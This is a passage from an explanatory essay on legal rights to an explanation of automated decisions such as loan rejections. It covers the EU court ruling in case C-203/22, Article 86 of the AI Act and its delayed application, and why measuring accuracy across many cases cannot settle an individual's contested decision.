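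An explanation can also help someone contest a single decision. A trial or an accuracy test measures results across many cases, so Ruth can't use it to find out whether rejecting her loan application was one of the program's mistakes. If the lender tells her that the program recorded a short contract, she can check whether that is correct.

### When the law requires an explanation

In some cases a person has a legal right to an explanation, however accurate the program is. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. Under European data protection law, she had a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

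The court held that the company behind the credit check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough. The full list of weights that Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation would therefore not be enough either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see.

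The court's suggestion comes close to requiring causal dependence between the inputs and the decision, but it doesn't specify which changes to try. Ruth's lender could truthfully say that neither a longer contract nor a different postcode would have helped her, without mentioning that the two together would have.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people to ask what role an AI system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The right also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions that significantly harm someone's interests and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people for loans or jobs.

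Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and seems to have kept that date. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 in cases like Ruth's. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so she may have trouble using it before then.

Article 86 is also less precise about dependence. The natural way to establish the system's role is to ask whether the loan officer would have decided differently without its output. The article doesn't specify this test, so a lender might try to comply by listing the facts it considered without saying which of them made a difference.

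Both laws concern the lender's decision, and neither requires the lender to describe the program's internal mechanism or to show that short contracts cause people to default.

These rights also don't cover every important decision. If a radiologist uses AI to read a woman's scan, she probably can't use either right, because a person makes the decision and Article 86 doesn't cover ordinary diagnostic programs. She can still check the result, since a biopsy can show whether a suspicious lump is cancer. Ruth has no such test, because once the lender rejects her, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid the loan. The lender can't count her, or anyone else it rejects, among the program's successes or mistakes, so the program's accuracy is a poor substitute for giving her the reasons for the rejection.
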